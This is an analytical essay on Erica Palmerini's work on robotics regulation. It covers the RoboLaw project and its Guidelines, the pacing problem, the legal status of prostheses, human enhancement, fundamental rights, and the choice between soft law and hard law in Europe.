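# Erica Palmerini on Law, Technology and the Regulation of Robotics

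## Palmerini, the RoboLaw project and the essays

Erica Palmerini is a scholar of private law at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna, a university in Pisa. From 2012 to 2014 she coordinated RoboLaw ("Regulating Emerging Robotic Technologies in Europe: Robotics facing Law and Ethics"), a European research project on how the law should deal with robots. In her writing for the project and her later reassessments of it, she repeatedly asks how law and technology shape each other and whether law can keep up. She also asks when codes and voluntary standards suffice and when a field needs binding law, and whether legislators should write rules specifically for robots or rules that apply to any technology.

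Palmerini answered some of these questions alone and others with co-authors. The authorship of each text matters because readers can easily mistake a colleague's proposal for hers.

### A private lawyer among engineers

According to Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna, Palmerini is an associate professor of private law, which governs dealings between persons, such as contracts, property, family and compensation for harm. She works on medical law, bioethics, law and technology, and tort law (the rules on who pays when one person injures another). Before RoboLaw, she worked on genetic identity, disability and discrimination with funding from the Italian research ministry. After RoboLaw, she worked on a project on drones in Tuscany.

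This background shows in how she brings robots into legal discussion. Palmerini (2017), in *Robótica y derecho*, the Spanish version of a 2016 Italian article, identifies three ways a robot can raise legal problems: it can cause harm, take part in a contract, or become part of a body. A care robot that lifts a patient out of bed may injure the patient. A robot may buy food or medicine for the person it looks after. With an advanced prosthesis, lawyers must ask again where the body ends and what "physical integrity" covers. These are all standard topics of private law, and none of them depends on science-fiction technology.

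RoboLaw grew out of DustBot, a European project of 2006 to 2009 that built a robot to collect urban waste. The robot had permission to drive through the streets of Peccioli, a small town near Pisa, and lawyers and engineers worked together on the legal problems of testing it there. According to Palmerini, the collaboration started with individual cases like this one and then widened to the possibilities and risks of robotics in general.

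### What RoboLaw set out to do

RoboLaw cost €1.9m, of which the European Commission paid €1.4m, according to an *Economist* article excerpted in Siegel's *Robot jurisprudence* (2014). *Regulatory challenges of robotics* (Leenes, Palmerini and colleagues, 2017) names four universities behind the project: the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna, Tilburg, Reading and Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich. Humboldt University in Berlin also contributed a report on human enhancement, the use of technology to raise human abilities.

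Leenes and colleagues call RoboLaw the first project devoted entirely to law and robotics to receive money from the Commission's research framework programmes. The project's *Final Report Summary*, published on the Commission's research portal, CORDIS, acknowledges that legal scholars had already been asking since the 1980s whether intelligent machines would need new rules on liability or legal status. Most of that earlier work dealt with software agents, and much of it was sketchy and not tied to any actual legal system.

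The project's two research questions were whether existing legal frameworks are adequate and workable now that robots are spreading, and how robotics affects the norms, values and social processes that people care about. A lawyer could easily have left out the second question, which is about how the technology affects the standards by which people judge it.

The main objective of the original proposal, as CORDIS records it, was to find out how emerging (bio-)robotics, such as bionics and neural interfaces, bears on "hard versus soft law", with a special focus on human enhancement. By the end, the project still dealt with the choice between hard and soft law, but enhancement was one of several topics, and the team had put much of its effort into cars, surgical robots, prostheses and care robots.

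Four terms run through all of these texts.

- **Regulation** is any intentional attempt to influence people's behaviour. Leenes and colleagues take over the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's list of four means: law, social norms, markets, and the design of technology itself. A speed bump is regulation in this sense, just as a speed limit is. It also follows that the people who design, build or work with robots are the ones under regulation, and the robots are not.
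- **Hard law** consists of binding rules that courts or authorities can enforce, such as statutes and EU regulations.
- **Soft law** consists of instruments that guide conduct without binding anyone: codes of conduct, guidelines, voluntary standards. It can still have legal effects. Palmerini points out, in a paper for the European Parliament that appeared in *Upcoming Issues of EU Law* (2014), by Heusel, Ballesteros and colleagues, that technical standards help courts decide what counts as negligence or due care.
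- **Legal certainty** is the ability of people to know in advance what the law requires of them.

According to CORDIS, RoboLaw started from a request by robotics researchers and manufacturers, who said they lacked legal certainty. They claimed that they could not properly judge the risks and duties of their work until somebody had analysed how robotics and regulation affect each other. Palmerini repeats the complaint almost word for word in the 2014 Parliament paper, but adds that the roboticists are also waiting for "consequent regulatory options". The addition is substantial because it turns a request for legal analysis into a request for regulatory action. A manufacturer who does not know which liability rules apply to a care robot may get the answer from a good legal commentary, without a new statute.

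Neither passage cites a survey to show that the industry felt this way. Palmerini gives better support in the 2016 article, where she cites two strategy documents, a European robotics roadmap and a British one, that list missing regulation among the non-technical barriers to a robotics market. Both come from bodies that wanted the market to grow. They are decent evidence that the sector saw a gap in regulation, but weak evidence that the gap had stopped anyone from building anything.

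### The Pisa workshop and the 2012 essay

Palmerini later divided RoboLaw's work into four lines. The first had little to do with robots as such. It covered the kinds of rules that govern science and technology: what soft law can add to binding legislation, where its limits lie, and what happens when private bodies write the technical standards that everyone follows. The other three were a taxonomy of robots, the debate on human enhancement, and the legal research proper, on liability and on particular machines.

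For that purpose the project held a workshop in Pisa on 21 and 22 June 2012, which Palmerini opened as project coordinator. The programme, Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna's *Regulating Technological Development at the Intersection of Science and Law* (2012), lists eleven other speakers, and only two of their titles mention robots. The first day covered theory. Stefano Rodotà of the University of Rome La Sapienza spoke on technology and regulation as "a two-way discourse", Bert-Jaap Koops of Tilburg on the dimensions of technology regulation, and Fabrizio Cafaggi of the European University Institute on technical standards and private regulation across borders. The second day covered cases, including farming and food, telecommunications, electricity and the standardisation of robots. The organisers evidently expected to learn about robots from fields where regulators already had some experience.

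A year later, Palmerini and Stradella (2013) turned the talks into a book, *Law and Technology*, with chapters by all eleven speakers and several new ones, including one on medical guidelines as something between soft and hard law. Palmerini's co-editor, Elettra Stradella, a scholar of comparative public law at the University of Pisa, wrote the concluding chapter. The 360-page volume was the first in a RoboLaw series at Pisa University Press. Palmerini's introduction, *The interplay between law and technology, or the RoboLaw project in context* (2013), is on pages 7 to 24, before the chapters by Rodotà, Koops and Cafaggi.

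The essay comes from the workshop of June 2012, but the print edition of *Law and technology* came out in June 2013. The bookseller's record describes the book's contents as papers from the 2012 conference. "The 2012 essay" is a convenient name, but the printed introduction may well differ from what Palmerini told the audience in Pisa, since according to CORDIS the speakers added further reflections to their talks for the book.

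According to the same final report, the workshop and the volume were meant to provide the background for the rest of the project by examining the interplay of law, science and technology, placing the project in that context, and weighing non-binding against mandatory instruments. The concluding chapter was meant to draw lessons for the guidelines that the project had to deliver to the Commission. "Interplay" and "context" are also the two main words in the title of Palmerini's essay, so the introduction presumably covered the first part of this work.

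The chapter's argument is harder to establish. The publisher sells the chapter, and no open copy is easy to find. Palmerini later described it only in a footnote, which recommends it on the complex link between innovation and regulation in robotics but doesn't give its thesis. In the blurb for the volume, the publisher claims that hard law is often inadequate for technology and that soft law may be preferable, but the book has seventeen contributors, so the blurb is poor evidence of what any one of them argued. Palmerini's positions therefore have to come from the texts that followed.

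### The later texts and their authors

The project's main product was the *Guidelines on Regulating Robotics*, a set of recommendations for European policymakers. According to the account that Siegel excerpted, the consortium released them on 22 September 2014 and presented them at the European Parliament two days later. An Italian review, *Le Guidelines on Regulating Robotics* (2015), puts their adoption in May of that year. The guidelines are a collective work, though Palmerini's name comes first when she cites them. Tilburg studied the cars, Sant'Anna and Munich the surgical robots, and Sant'Anna alone the prostheses and care robots.

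The Guidelines were meant to settle whether robots need new rules or whether existing law can cope. The team concluded that the field is too broad for a single answer and went through the four applications one at a time:

- For automated cars, the worry was that product liability (the manufacturer's duty to pay for harm from a defective product) might keep the cars off the market. The Tilburg researchers found such a chilling effect distinctly possible. They suggested that insurance could soften it without removing the manufacturer's incentive to build safe vehicles, and they recommended a serious look at the Swedish system, in which victims claim on first-party insurance.
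- For surgical robots, European law already controlled the safety of the device and ignored the skill of the surgeon at the console. The proposal was special training, with an exam and a European certificate at the end.
- For robotic prostheses, the difficulty is that a limb takes part in everything its wearer does, so the maker could face claims over an unlimited range of accidents. The Guidelines proposed a no-fault fund, with contributions from manufacturers and possibly from states, that would compensate victims without proof of a defect.
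- For care robots, much of the discussion concerned dignity and isolation: whether a machine that feeds or bathes an old person adds to that person's independence or replaces human company.

The Italian reviewer judged existing law more harshly than the project did, calling the European framework inadequate and full of gaps and accusing the EU of an ostrich policy towards new technology. According to CORDIS's summary, RoboLaw concluded that some robots might warrant new, finely tailored rules, but that "smart adaptation of existing laws" would probably be enough in many fields.

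The Guidelines found readers in Brussels. In *A European perspective on robot law*, Weng (2016) interviewed Mady Delvaux-Stehres, the member of the European Parliament who drafted its report on civil law rules for robots. She had learned about RoboLaw at a workshop in autumn 2014 and said its outcome "laid the cornerstone of our work". Her account is first-hand evidence that the project helped to put robots on the Parliament's agenda, but it does not make Palmerini responsible for the resolution the Parliament passed in February 2017.

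The 2014 Parliament paper, "Regulating Robotics: a Challenge for Europe", dates from the same week as the release of the Guidelines. Palmerini wrote it with Andrea Bertolini, then a postdoctoral researcher in private law at Sant'Anna, for a workshop of the Parliament's legal affairs committee on 24 September. The opening notes list who wrote each chapter. Palmerini wrote chapter 2, on Europe's role and the choice between soft and hard law, and chapter 3, on fundamental rights and responsible research and innovation (an EU research policy that asks innovation to be ethically acceptable and directed at social needs). She also wrote section 5.1, on healthcare robots, and chapter 9, on human enhancement. Bertolini wrote the rest, including the chapters on liability and on standardisation. The executive summary, which the notes assign to neither of them, includes a suggestion that the law might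 one day recognise a personal robot as a legal person, much as it recognises a company. The suggestion appears in a passage on liability rules, which were Bertolini's subject, and nothing in the paper shows that Palmerini shared the idea.

Palmerini wrote the 2016 essay "Robotica e diritto" alone, and it is the fullest of her openly available solo texts. An Italian journal on civil liability published it, and a Colombian journal of private law published Indira Díaz Lindao's Spanish translation in 2017. Palmerini looks back on RoboLaw, asks whether robots deserve separate legal study, and discusses consumer protection, safety, liability and enhancement. She also criticizes alternatives that others had proposed to ordinary liability rules. The Spanish version mentions the Parliament's vote of 16 February 2017, so it is probably an update as well as a translation.

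The 2017 joint article, "Regulatory challenges of robotics", began as a draft that RoboLaw delivered as one of its final outputs. CORDIS's summary lists it for a journal issue in 2015, but it came out in March 2017 in *Law, Innovation and Technology*, with references to work from 2016 and 2017. Ronald Leenes of Tilburg is the first of six authors and Palmerini is the second. Koops and Bertolini are among the others. The article presents the project's main conclusions as four dilemmas for regulators, beginning with how to keep up with technological advances. Unlike the 2014 paper, it is not divided among its authors, so its claims belong to the group.

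Later in 2017 Palmerini published a paper on the Parliament's February resolution, *Regulating Robotics in Europe: a Perplexed View*, in the Swiss online journal *Jusletter IT*. One section returns to RoboLaw and to the charge of "robotic exceptionalism", the objection that lawyers who single out robots treat ordinary legal problems as new. Later sections compare a "horizontal" approach with rules for specific sectors.

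## How law and technology shape each other, and whether law can keep pace

Lawyers who write about new technology often start by complaining that it changes faster than legislators and regulators can respond, which scholars call the pacing problem. Palmerini takes up this complaint in chapter 2 of the 2014 Parliament paper, part of the collection by Heusel and colleagues. She writes that innovation outpaces regulators' ability to step in when a new product emerges, and that conventional legal instruments cope badly with fast and sometimes abrupt changes.

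Palmerini makes the complaint more precise by borrowing the idea of "regulatory connection" from the legal scholars Roger Brownsword and Morag Goodwin. Rules are connected to a technology when they fit it. Regulators first have to work out what rules a new technology needs (getting connected), then maintain the fit as the technology changes after it has become established (staying connected). Where the fit has failed, they have to deal with disconnection. Palmerini discusses the first two tasks in her main text and mentions disconnection only in a footnote. Her emphasis on staying connected implies that a well-drafted statute on robots would not end the problem.

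In *Regulatory connection I*, Brownsword and Goodwin (2012) quote the internet writer John Perry Barlow, who thought that law adapts "at a pace second only to geology in its stateliness" and that the mismatch is permanent, but they do not commit themselves to his view. In *Regulatory connection II*, Brownsword and Goodwin (2012) find that rules flexible enough to move with a technology are less predictable for the people who have to obey them, and that no drafting technique removes this tension. Palmerini's first remedy for law's slowness is soft law, which she goes on to doubt.

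Palmerini's best evidence for disconnection comes from medical devices. Her 2016 essay examines the 1990 European directive on active implants, which deals mainly with devices such as pacemakers and insulin pumps. Newer implants connect to the nervous system and may exchange data wirelessly, so an outsider could interfere with them. American regulators had begun to address that risk, but the directive did not cover it. Revision of the European rules began in 2008, and according to Leenes and colleagues, negotiators agreed on a text only in June 2016, with formal adoption still to come in 2017. The agreed text contained little on cybersecurity. This example supports the argument that there is a pacing problem, though it covers only one field and one legislature.

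### Too early, too late, or already regulated

Leenes and colleagues explain why legislating sooner can backfire. Premature and intrusive legislation may hamper research and burden firms, and people may never see the benefits of the technology. Yet the lack of a reliable legal environment may also hinder innovation. They call this a paradox, though it looks more like a trade-off. Legislators can remove uncertainty early with a clear rule, but they risk getting it wrong because they know less than they would later. If they wait, firms are left guessing in the meantime.

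The article connects this to a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. When a technology is new, regulators know too little about its effects to control it well. By the time they know more, the technology is so entrenched that intervening is expensive or impossible. The article proposes that industry and regulators share responsibility and keep reflecting on where a technology is heading, so that they don't have to decide everything at once. This may well improve the eventual decision, but it leaves open when a legislator should stop reflecting and impose binding rules.

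They are also suspicious of the complaint that the law lags behind technology. People often make it as a "knee-jerk reaction", without having looked at either, and civil liability has coped quite well with many past inventions.

Bertolini, their co-author, had put this much more strongly in *RoboLaw* (2014), an article for the robotics news site Robohub, which claims that "the law is faster than any technological development". Suppose somebody invents a time machine tomorrow and the first traveller never comes back. The traveller's spouse can sue the inventors. A judge will have to decide whether the inventors are liable only for carelessness or regardless of fault, whether there was a valid contract, and whether rules on travel through space also cover travel through time. The judge might decide badly but is not allowed to refuse to decide. Some law therefore applies to every new machine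 from the moment it exists, so the useful question is how to regulate it, not whether to.

I find no good reply to this as an argument that there is no legal vacuum. Brownsword and Goodwin make the similar but more cautious point that general doctrines such as product liability and informed consent apply even to technologies that have no specific rules.

Much of the pacing problem remains, starting with the lack of legal certainty. Before building the time machine, its inventors would have wanted to know everything that the judge must now settle. Telling them that a court will eventually have an answer does not help them much, and this was the roboticists' original complaint.

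Existing law may also give a bad answer, as Bertolini accepts. A prosthesis maker that is strictly liable and can sell to only a few patients may decide never to develop the device. It follows, according to Robohub, that opponents of robots should often prefer legislative inertia to new rules. Bertolini also doubts that strict product liability always makes products safer, because accidents did not increase after the United States shielded aircraft manufacturers from some lawsuits. That evidence is suggestive, but aircraft makers have other strong reasons to avoid crashes, which a start-up making robotic hands may lack.

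Driverless cars show how an old rule can obstruct new technology. The 1968 Vienna Convention on road traffic requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times. In one sense the law was decades ahead of the technology, and Palmerini concludes that this requirement plausibly kept fully autonomous cars off public roads in Europe. An amendment in force since March 2016 allows automated systems that a driver can override or switch off, but it does not cover cars with nobody in them.

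Finally, some protection has to work before anyone gets hurt. If a hacker makes an implant malfunction, a court can apply ordinary liability rules and award damages. Palmerini points out that this does not give patients the security they could expect, and she wants devices to meet technical requirements before they go on sale. Judges cannot set up a testing regime while deciding a lawsuit. So Bertolini's reply works best for compensation and worst for safety approval, and the pacing problem becomes mostly one of revising rules that already apply.

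### What prostheses do to legal categories

Robotic prostheses are harder to legislate for than drivers, because they upset the categories that lawyers use to decide which rules apply. A legislator can revise a rule about drivers without rethinking what a driver is for.

Prostheses and implants raise questions about the legal line between persons and things. A broken arm is a personal injury and a broken bicycle is property damage, and the compensation differs. An artificial arm in a shop is clearly a thing, but Leenes and colleagues ask what it becomes once its wearer can no longer take it off. Engineers have a reason to build such devices, because the skull weakens brain signals and sensors inside it work better than sensors outside. The article's examples are Neil Harbisson, who cannot see colour and has an antenna fixed to his skull that turns colours into sounds, and Christian Kandlbauer,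 a double amputee with one prosthesis that used signals from the nervous system.

The six authors suggest that a device that has become part of the body could receive the body's full constitutional protection. An employer then could not make the wearer remove it or switch it off, except perhaps for safety. Limits on searching a person's body would also cover any recordings stored in the prosthesis.

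Palmerini reaches a similar result on her own in the 2016 essay, and gives a reason for it. An implanted device takes on the legal status of the body part it replaces, because the law protects the body for the sake of life, health and identity, and the device now serves those interests. She relies on two cases:

- In 1993 the German Federal Court of Justice dealt with a clinic that had destroyed a man's frozen sperm. It treated the loss as an injury to his body, although the sample was nowhere near him.
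- An airline crew damaged the robotic wheelchair of a quadriplegic American veteran, who had to stay in bed during the long repair. The insurer agreed to pay on the scale for bodily injury.

Neither case fully supports the conclusion. The German court treated frozen human tissue as part of the body, which is quite different from treating a machine that way. The wheelchair case does concern a machine, but it ended with an insurer's decision, and Palmerini's source for it is the veteran's own lawyer. Together, the cases show that the idea is workable and that at least one court has been willing to treat something outside the skin as part of the body.

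The six-author article argues that legal frameworks need fundamental revision, starting with what society wants to achieve by protecting bodily integrity. But in her solo essay, Palmerini thinks the present system can already protect people who merge with their devices, at least where the device serves a fundamental interest. Goold, Auckland and Maslen, an Oxford-based team whose work appears in Motherboard's *Is Harm to a Prosthetic Limb Property Damage or Personal Injury?*, seem less sure of existing law. They suggest it might need to classify interference with a prosthesis similarly to assault or battery.

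Palmerini's optimism seems justified for compensation, where judges can interpret the notion of a body broadly. It is less justified for crime, because courts should not extend offences to cover new conduct, and she concedes that criminal law seems unprepared for attacks on implants that involve no physical contact. If a manufacturer uses a licence agreement to restrict what people do with a device that is now part of them, she expects general contract law to be enough, since courts can strike out terms that limit a fundamental right.

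### Therapy and enhancement

The distinction between therapy and enhancement is even harder to defend. In chapter 9 of the 2014 Parliament paper, Palmerini explains that it presupposes an objective concept of health and a scientific notion of normal functioning. Both depend on culture and change over time. She keeps the distinction anyway because health systems and insurers use it to decide what they will pay for.

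European device law also distinguished therapy from enhancement, with odd results. The directives covered devices with a medical purpose, and the manufacturer declared that purpose. A brain implant for improving a healthy person's memory could therefore escape the rules that applied to an equally invasive implant for a patient. The revised legislation narrows this gap. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, it may cover products with no medical purpose, including implants purely for enhancement, if they work like medical devices and carry similar risks. Palmerini had observed that the proposed legislation would guarantee only minimum safety, which is a separate matter from whether people should be free to enhance themselves at all.

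Palmerini rejects the view that enhancement is simply a private choice. A person with X-ray vision could invade other people's privacy. If enhancement became common, people who preferred to do without it would face pressure to conform, and new inequalities could arise between enhanced and unenhanced people. She insists on a right to refuse, citing deaf people who decline cochlear implants because they regard deafness as part of who they are and not as a disability.

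Her appeal to human dignity is less convincing. She admits in the 2016 essay that the word has so many meanings that some are almost opposites, and she recommends using it sparingly. She takes it to mean the uniqueness of each person, and uses it to argue against interventions that reduce human diversity or standardise the species. But many enhancements would increase diversity. Harbisson's antenna, which also picks up infrared, has made him less like everyone else. Her argument works against pressure towards a single ideal body, but not against most individual enhancements.

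The joint article instead uses the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's capability approach. Regulators would ask what people are actually able to do and be, and how a robot changes that, without first having to define normal health. Palmerini's solo essay keeps therapy as a reference point. The right to health supports devices that restore a lost function, but it is at least debatable whether doctors should use their skills on devices that don't.

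Her practical advice also shifts. In 2014 she told the Parliament that the EU should adopt clear and timely guidelines on enhancement, alongside a public debate. The 2016 essay ends with hospital ethics committees judging case by case while the debate continues, which she thinks could move the law forward without "barreras demasiado autoritarias" (overly authoritarian barriers). The two positions are compatible, but in the essay she is more willing to let practice develop before the rules are set.

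### Rights as a limit and as a guide

Law also influences technology. In chapter 3 of the 2014 Parliament paper, Palmerini gives fundamental rights two roles in shaping what engineers build. These rights come from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights, and include dignity, privacy, non-discrimination, healthcare, and the rights of elderly and disabled people.

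As a limit, these rights require safeguards, if possible in the design of the robot itself. If neither careful design nor information for users can prevent harm to these rights, the responsible course is not to produce or deploy the robot, and a legal ban or moratorium could enforce this. Leenes and colleagues describe a smart home for a man with dementia that shows what careful design can look like. The system made him safer by turning off the cooker or the taps if he left them on for some time, but he kept control of his kitchen because he could override it.

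The corresponding passage of the joint article keeps the safeguards but omits any ban or moratorium. The article gives no reason for the omission, which alone doesn't show a change of mind.

Palmerini uses fundamental rights to judge which robots are desirable. She argues that robots which help to fulfil these rights should enjoy a favourable legal regime, so that firms have an incentive to develop them. Many lawyers would accept that rights restrict what a company may sell. Palmerini makes the stronger claim that rights can also justify treating one company's product better than another's.

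She ties both jobs to the EU's policy of responsible research and innovation. The policy also has a procedural requirement that people from many disciplines, and those whom the technology affects, should help identify the problems. The joint article discusses the difficulties more openly. Some participants have more power than others and can frame the problem to suit themselves. Policymakers also tend to see innovation as a cure for social problems, and goals such as security then override other values when they are weighed against each other.

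Palmerini uses healthcare robots as a worked example in section 5.1. European populations are ageing, carers are in short supply, and families carry too much of the burden. Care robots could fetch things, remind people to take medicine and help them move. Advanced prostheses could restore lost functions, and surgical robots could make operations more precise. These uses serve rights in the Charter, so the machines pass the test and deserve support.

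Care robots and robotic prostheses also threaten the rights they are supposed to serve. A care robot collects sensitive data in a person's home and may affect that person emotionally. A prosthesis linked to the nervous system raises questions of bodily integrity. Patients are vulnerable, and a partly autonomous robot may behave in ways that an impaired user cannot control. Palmerini therefore asks for stricter safety standards for these machines than for ordinary robots, and for incentives to develop them. She also wants better trial procedures, because the existing ones were mainly for medicines.

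Governments can consistently demand more of a product and subsidise it, which is roughly how they treat medicines. However, Palmerini assesses the robots largely by what their designers mean them to do. A care robot is "meant to" help old people live independently, but section 5.1 gives no trial results on whether it does so or leaves them with fewer human visitors. A right to healthcare also does not imply a right to robotic healthcare, since a government could spend the same money on more carers. Her test identifies candidates for favourable treatment, but someone would still have to check that they provide the intended benefits.

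### The argument for acting early

The 2014 Parliament paper also contains an argument that Europe must regulate robots soon or live with other countries' choices. Its fullest statement is in chapter 1, which Bertolini wrote, and it goes roughly as follows:

1. Robots will spread over the coming years and decades, and nobody can prevent it.
2. If Europe adopts very strict rules, its firms face higher initial costs. Competitors elsewhere develop the robots anyway and push the European firms out of the market.
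3. The competitors design their robots to the standards of their own countries.
4. The robots later reach Europe, unless it bans them, can enforce the ban, and withstands public demand for them.
5. Europe then has the robots and the foreign standards, and its strict rules have defeated their own purpose.

Bertolini says China and South Korea are already acting, and cites a 2008 Korean statute to promote the robot industry. The chapter adds that policy choices at this stage create path dependency, meaning early decisions narrow later ones.

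The third and fourth steps are the weak ones, because a foreign manufacturer has to follow European law to sell in Europe. Bertolini himself describes in chapter 8 how medical devices and machinery must meet European requirements before they can carry the marking that allows their sale, and a Korean prosthesis needs that marking as much as an Italian one. Part of the argument survives because, as he also notes there, these requirements are very general. The same directive covers exoskeletons and surgical gloves. Where European rules are that vague, a foreign designer's choices may fill the gap. Precise product rules would fix this, but they are needed only by the time the imports arrive, not necessarily before the industry exists.

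The steps are also a stronger argument against strict rules than against late ones. To show that rules are urgent, Bertolini also needs path dependency and the economic advantage of a head start. The economic case rests on a consultancy forecast that advanced robotics would be worth between $1.7 trillion and $4.5 trillion a year by 2025. That range is so wide that it is hard to say how much a few years' delay would cost.

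Bertolini's view is also in tension with Palmerini's chapter 3, which treats a ban or moratorium as a real last resort. Bertolini accepts that a prohibition could be effective, but only as an unlikely exception. If a ban can work, Europe does not have to accept whatever others build, but the threat of one is empty if no government can keep an unwanted robot out.

Palmerini's own case for European action is narrower and holds up better. In chapter 2 she argues that a coherent European framework would encourage innovation and make the European market more competitive. In chapter 9 she worries about what happens at borders inside the EU if one member state prohibits an enhancement procedure and another allows it. Clinics in the second country may want to advertise in the first, and people who have had the procedure will want to move there. A national ban is easy to get around when people and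 services can cross the border freely, and no marking on a product can stop a person who already has the implant from crossing. That is a good reason for member states to agree on common rules, though not a reason to do so by any particular date.

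## Soft law and hard law

Common European rules do not have to be binding. In chapter 2 of the 2014 Parliament paper, part of the collection by Heusel and colleagues, Palmerini argues for soft law, gives reasons to distrust it, and finally calls for a mix of soft and hard law. The chapter is barely four pages long, so she states several steps of her argument without defending them.

### The case for soft law

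Palmerini gives four reasons. First, robotics research crosses borders. Teams in several countries often work on the same robot, and a national statute applies only within one country, while a body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) can write standards for use in all of them. Second, soft law is easier to change than a statute, which helps regulators keep up with changing technology. Third, legislators can leave technical details to expert bodies, which can then amend them without a new vote in parliament. Fourth, the people who work in a field can write their own code of conduct, so they are more likely to accept it.

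Most of this supports delegation and international rules more than voluntary ones. An EU regulation also applies across borders, at least within Europe, and a legislator can empower an expert agency to issue and update binding rules. Voluntary rules mainly add reach beyond the EU and the goodwill of the people who follow them.

Bertolini gives the example of surgical robots in chapter 8 of the same paper. Any doctor could operate with a surgical robot if the hospital owned one, even without training. Many American lawsuits accused Intuitive Surgical, which makes the da Vinci robot, of failing to train surgeons properly. The company and the US Department of Defense then picked ten research institutions and hospitals to develop a training protocol. People who knew the machine wrote the protocol, and no legislature had to act. But it took lawsuits to start the work, and the company being sued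 helped choose who did it. Even with the protocol, Bertolini wanted the European certificate for surgeons that the Guidelines had proposed.

### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

A technical standard describes how to achieve a result, such as a robot arm that does not crush a hand. In the 2013 paper *Robotic Technologies and Fundamental Rights*, Koops, Di Carlo and three other RoboLaw members explain that such standards have no legal force of their own but can acquire legal status when courts refer to them.

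Suppose a care robot drops a patient, who sues the manufacturer for negligence. The court has to decide whether the company took due care. No statute specifies how to design a lifting arm carefully, so the patient's lawyer compares the robot with the ISO standard for personal care robots. The company will struggle to explain itself if it ignored the standard, but if it complied, it can use this in its defence, which lawyers call the regulatory compliance defence. Palmerini mentions this defence as one way standards affect who pays for an accident.

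The defence has limits. Bertolini notes that a manufacturer can meet European safety requirements for its product and still be liable when someone is hurt. He would like to change this for some robots, and thinks certification might justify a cap on liability, or even an exemption, if standards were strict, narrow and up to date. Palmerini does not make this proposal in her chapters.

Koops and colleagues add that a code of conduct can also work through the market. Buyers and business partners may treat it as a measure of quality, so a company that ignores it may lose sales. This probably works better with hospitals, which employ people to compare products, than with a family buying one robot for a grandparent.

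### Which objections hold up

Palmerini's first objection is that a code for many countries has to fit different legal systems. Its drafters can stick to generalities that nobody disputes or give detailed technical guidance on safety, but either way they do not address the ethical questions. This is a real problem, but binding law has it too. The European directives on medical devices were binding, yet so general that Bertolini wanted technical standards to make them specific. The vagueness comes largely from the number of countries that have to agree, and making the text binding would not remove it.

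The objection that nobody has to comply is much stronger. Leenes and colleagues, including Palmerini, expect companies to comply only where it suits them, and doubt that this protects less powerful people such as the users of robots. No drafting procedure can fix that, because a company that wants to save money on privacy can ignore an excellent code as easily as a bad one. The user often cannot see what the robot does with the data, so market pressure is weak, and a court gets involved only after the harm.

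Palmerini also worries about who writes the rules. Private bodies may lack legitimacy, their rules may be hard to obtain, and she thinks it debatable whether they would put constitutional values ahead of their own interests. Better procedure could meet much of this objection. Standards bodies could publish their drafts, give patients and consumers a real say, and explain why they rejected a comment. Palmerini wants them to respect the rule of law and encourage participation. The joint article cites Canada's drone rules as a case where participation failed, because civil society groups had no part in making them. It also warns that inviting every interested party risks regulatory capture, in which private interests steer the rules.

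Her more serious objection concerns fundamental rights. ISO writes safety standards for robots, and Palmerini thinks it should keep to safety. A committee of engineers can measure how hard a robot's arm may press against a person, but it has no comparable way to decide how much privacy an old woman should give up for a robot that can call an ambulance, and nobody has given it the authority to decide. Adding seats to the committee might improve the answer but would not supply that authority. This is a good argument against giving technical bodies the final say on rights, but not against every kind of soft law, since a code of conduct can be written to cover privacy or dignity.

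Palmerini calls the lack of legal certainty the more important problem, but her argument proves less than she suggests. An engineer learns more from a detailed standard than from a statute that demands a "safe" product, but has no assurance that a court or an authority will accept the standard as good enough. A legislator can provide that assurance by giving the standard legal effect, so her objection is a reason to combine soft law with hard law rather than prefer one of them.

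Koops and colleagues were more hopeful about soft law. They saw shared norms, standards and guidelines as a way to connect abstract rights to everyday work with robots. A designer cannot tell from the right to privacy alone, for instance, whether a care robot may enter a bedroom. A guideline could include details such as their example of a robot that does the equivalent of knocking and waits for an invitation. Judges could then consult the guideline when rights conflict, without being bound by it.

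Koops and his four co-authors think soft law offers enough legal certainty and Palmerini does not, but they compare it with different things. They compare it with leaving everything to judges, case by case, while she compares it with a European legal framework. Guidelines can easily be more predictable than case-by-case rulings and less predictable than a legal framework, so the two views need not conflict. By 2017 Koops had also co-authored the joint article, which allows soft law only to complement a rights-based approach and, where possible, fill in its details.

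### The combined model and the nanotechnology code

Palmerini's proposal has three layers:

- a European frame of principles, based on the fundamental rights that member states already share;
- a non-binding European code to guide researchers, companies and public authorities;
- binding EU rules on specific matters, among which she names liability, privacy, safety standards and the qualifications of staff.

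The binding rules could cover a single application or a theme, such as liability, that concerns many technologies. She would use them where a technology is valuable to society, serves important interests and needs strong guarantees. These criteria are sensible, but they leave open how valuable or risky a robot has to be before a code is no longer enough. Care robots, prostheses and surgical robots would all seem to qualify, which leaves the code mainly for research and less sensitive machines.

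Palmerini's model for the code is one that the European Commission recommended to member states in February 2008 and reprinted in *A code of conduct for responsible nanosciences and nanotechnologies research* (2009). That code is voluntary and complements existing law. Its seven principles are meaning, sustainability, precaution, inclusiveness, excellence, innovation and accountability. Under "meaning", for example, research should be comprehensible to the public and respect fundamental rights. The Commission planned to revise the code every two years.

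Palmerini would add a reward for companies that follow the code. If a company designs and makes a robot in line with it, the robot "should be considered both safe and ethically acceptable", and therefore fit for sale throughout the European market. Companies would comply because it gave them an advantage over their competitors.

The 2008 code offered nothing like this. The EU-funded NANOCODE project consulted more than 400 people and organisations in some twenty countries. According to its final report on CORDIS, awareness and implementation of the code were very limited. Only about half of the relevant people in research, industry and public authorities had heard of it. Those who knew of it often liked its principles but could not tell how to comply. Many wanted it backed by rewards or penalties. The French and German versions translated "accountability" as "responsibility", which made some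 researchers fear legal liability for what others later did with their work.

Palmerini does not discuss the draft recommendations that the project presented in Brussels in September 2011, three years before she proposed the code as a model. They partly support her, since the project also wanted to keep the code voluntary and make it worth following. One option, which proved controversial, was to give those who complied priority for public research money. But the project also found that the code first needed concrete criteria for verifying compliance. Palmerini's reward depends on such criteria, which the code lacked.

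### Can a code show that a robot is safe and ethical?

A legal presumption shifts the burden of proof. If a company follows the code, authorities assume that its robot meets the legal requirements unless somebody shows otherwise. This works only if the robot has a binding requirement to meet, the code is precise enough to check against, and somebody checks compliance. A non-binding code cannot create the presumption by itself because national authorities could ignore it, so legislators would have to write the presumption into binding law.

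A presumption of safety is reasonable under those conditions. Engineers can test whether a robot arm stops when it touches someone, and EU product law already uses technical standards in this way.

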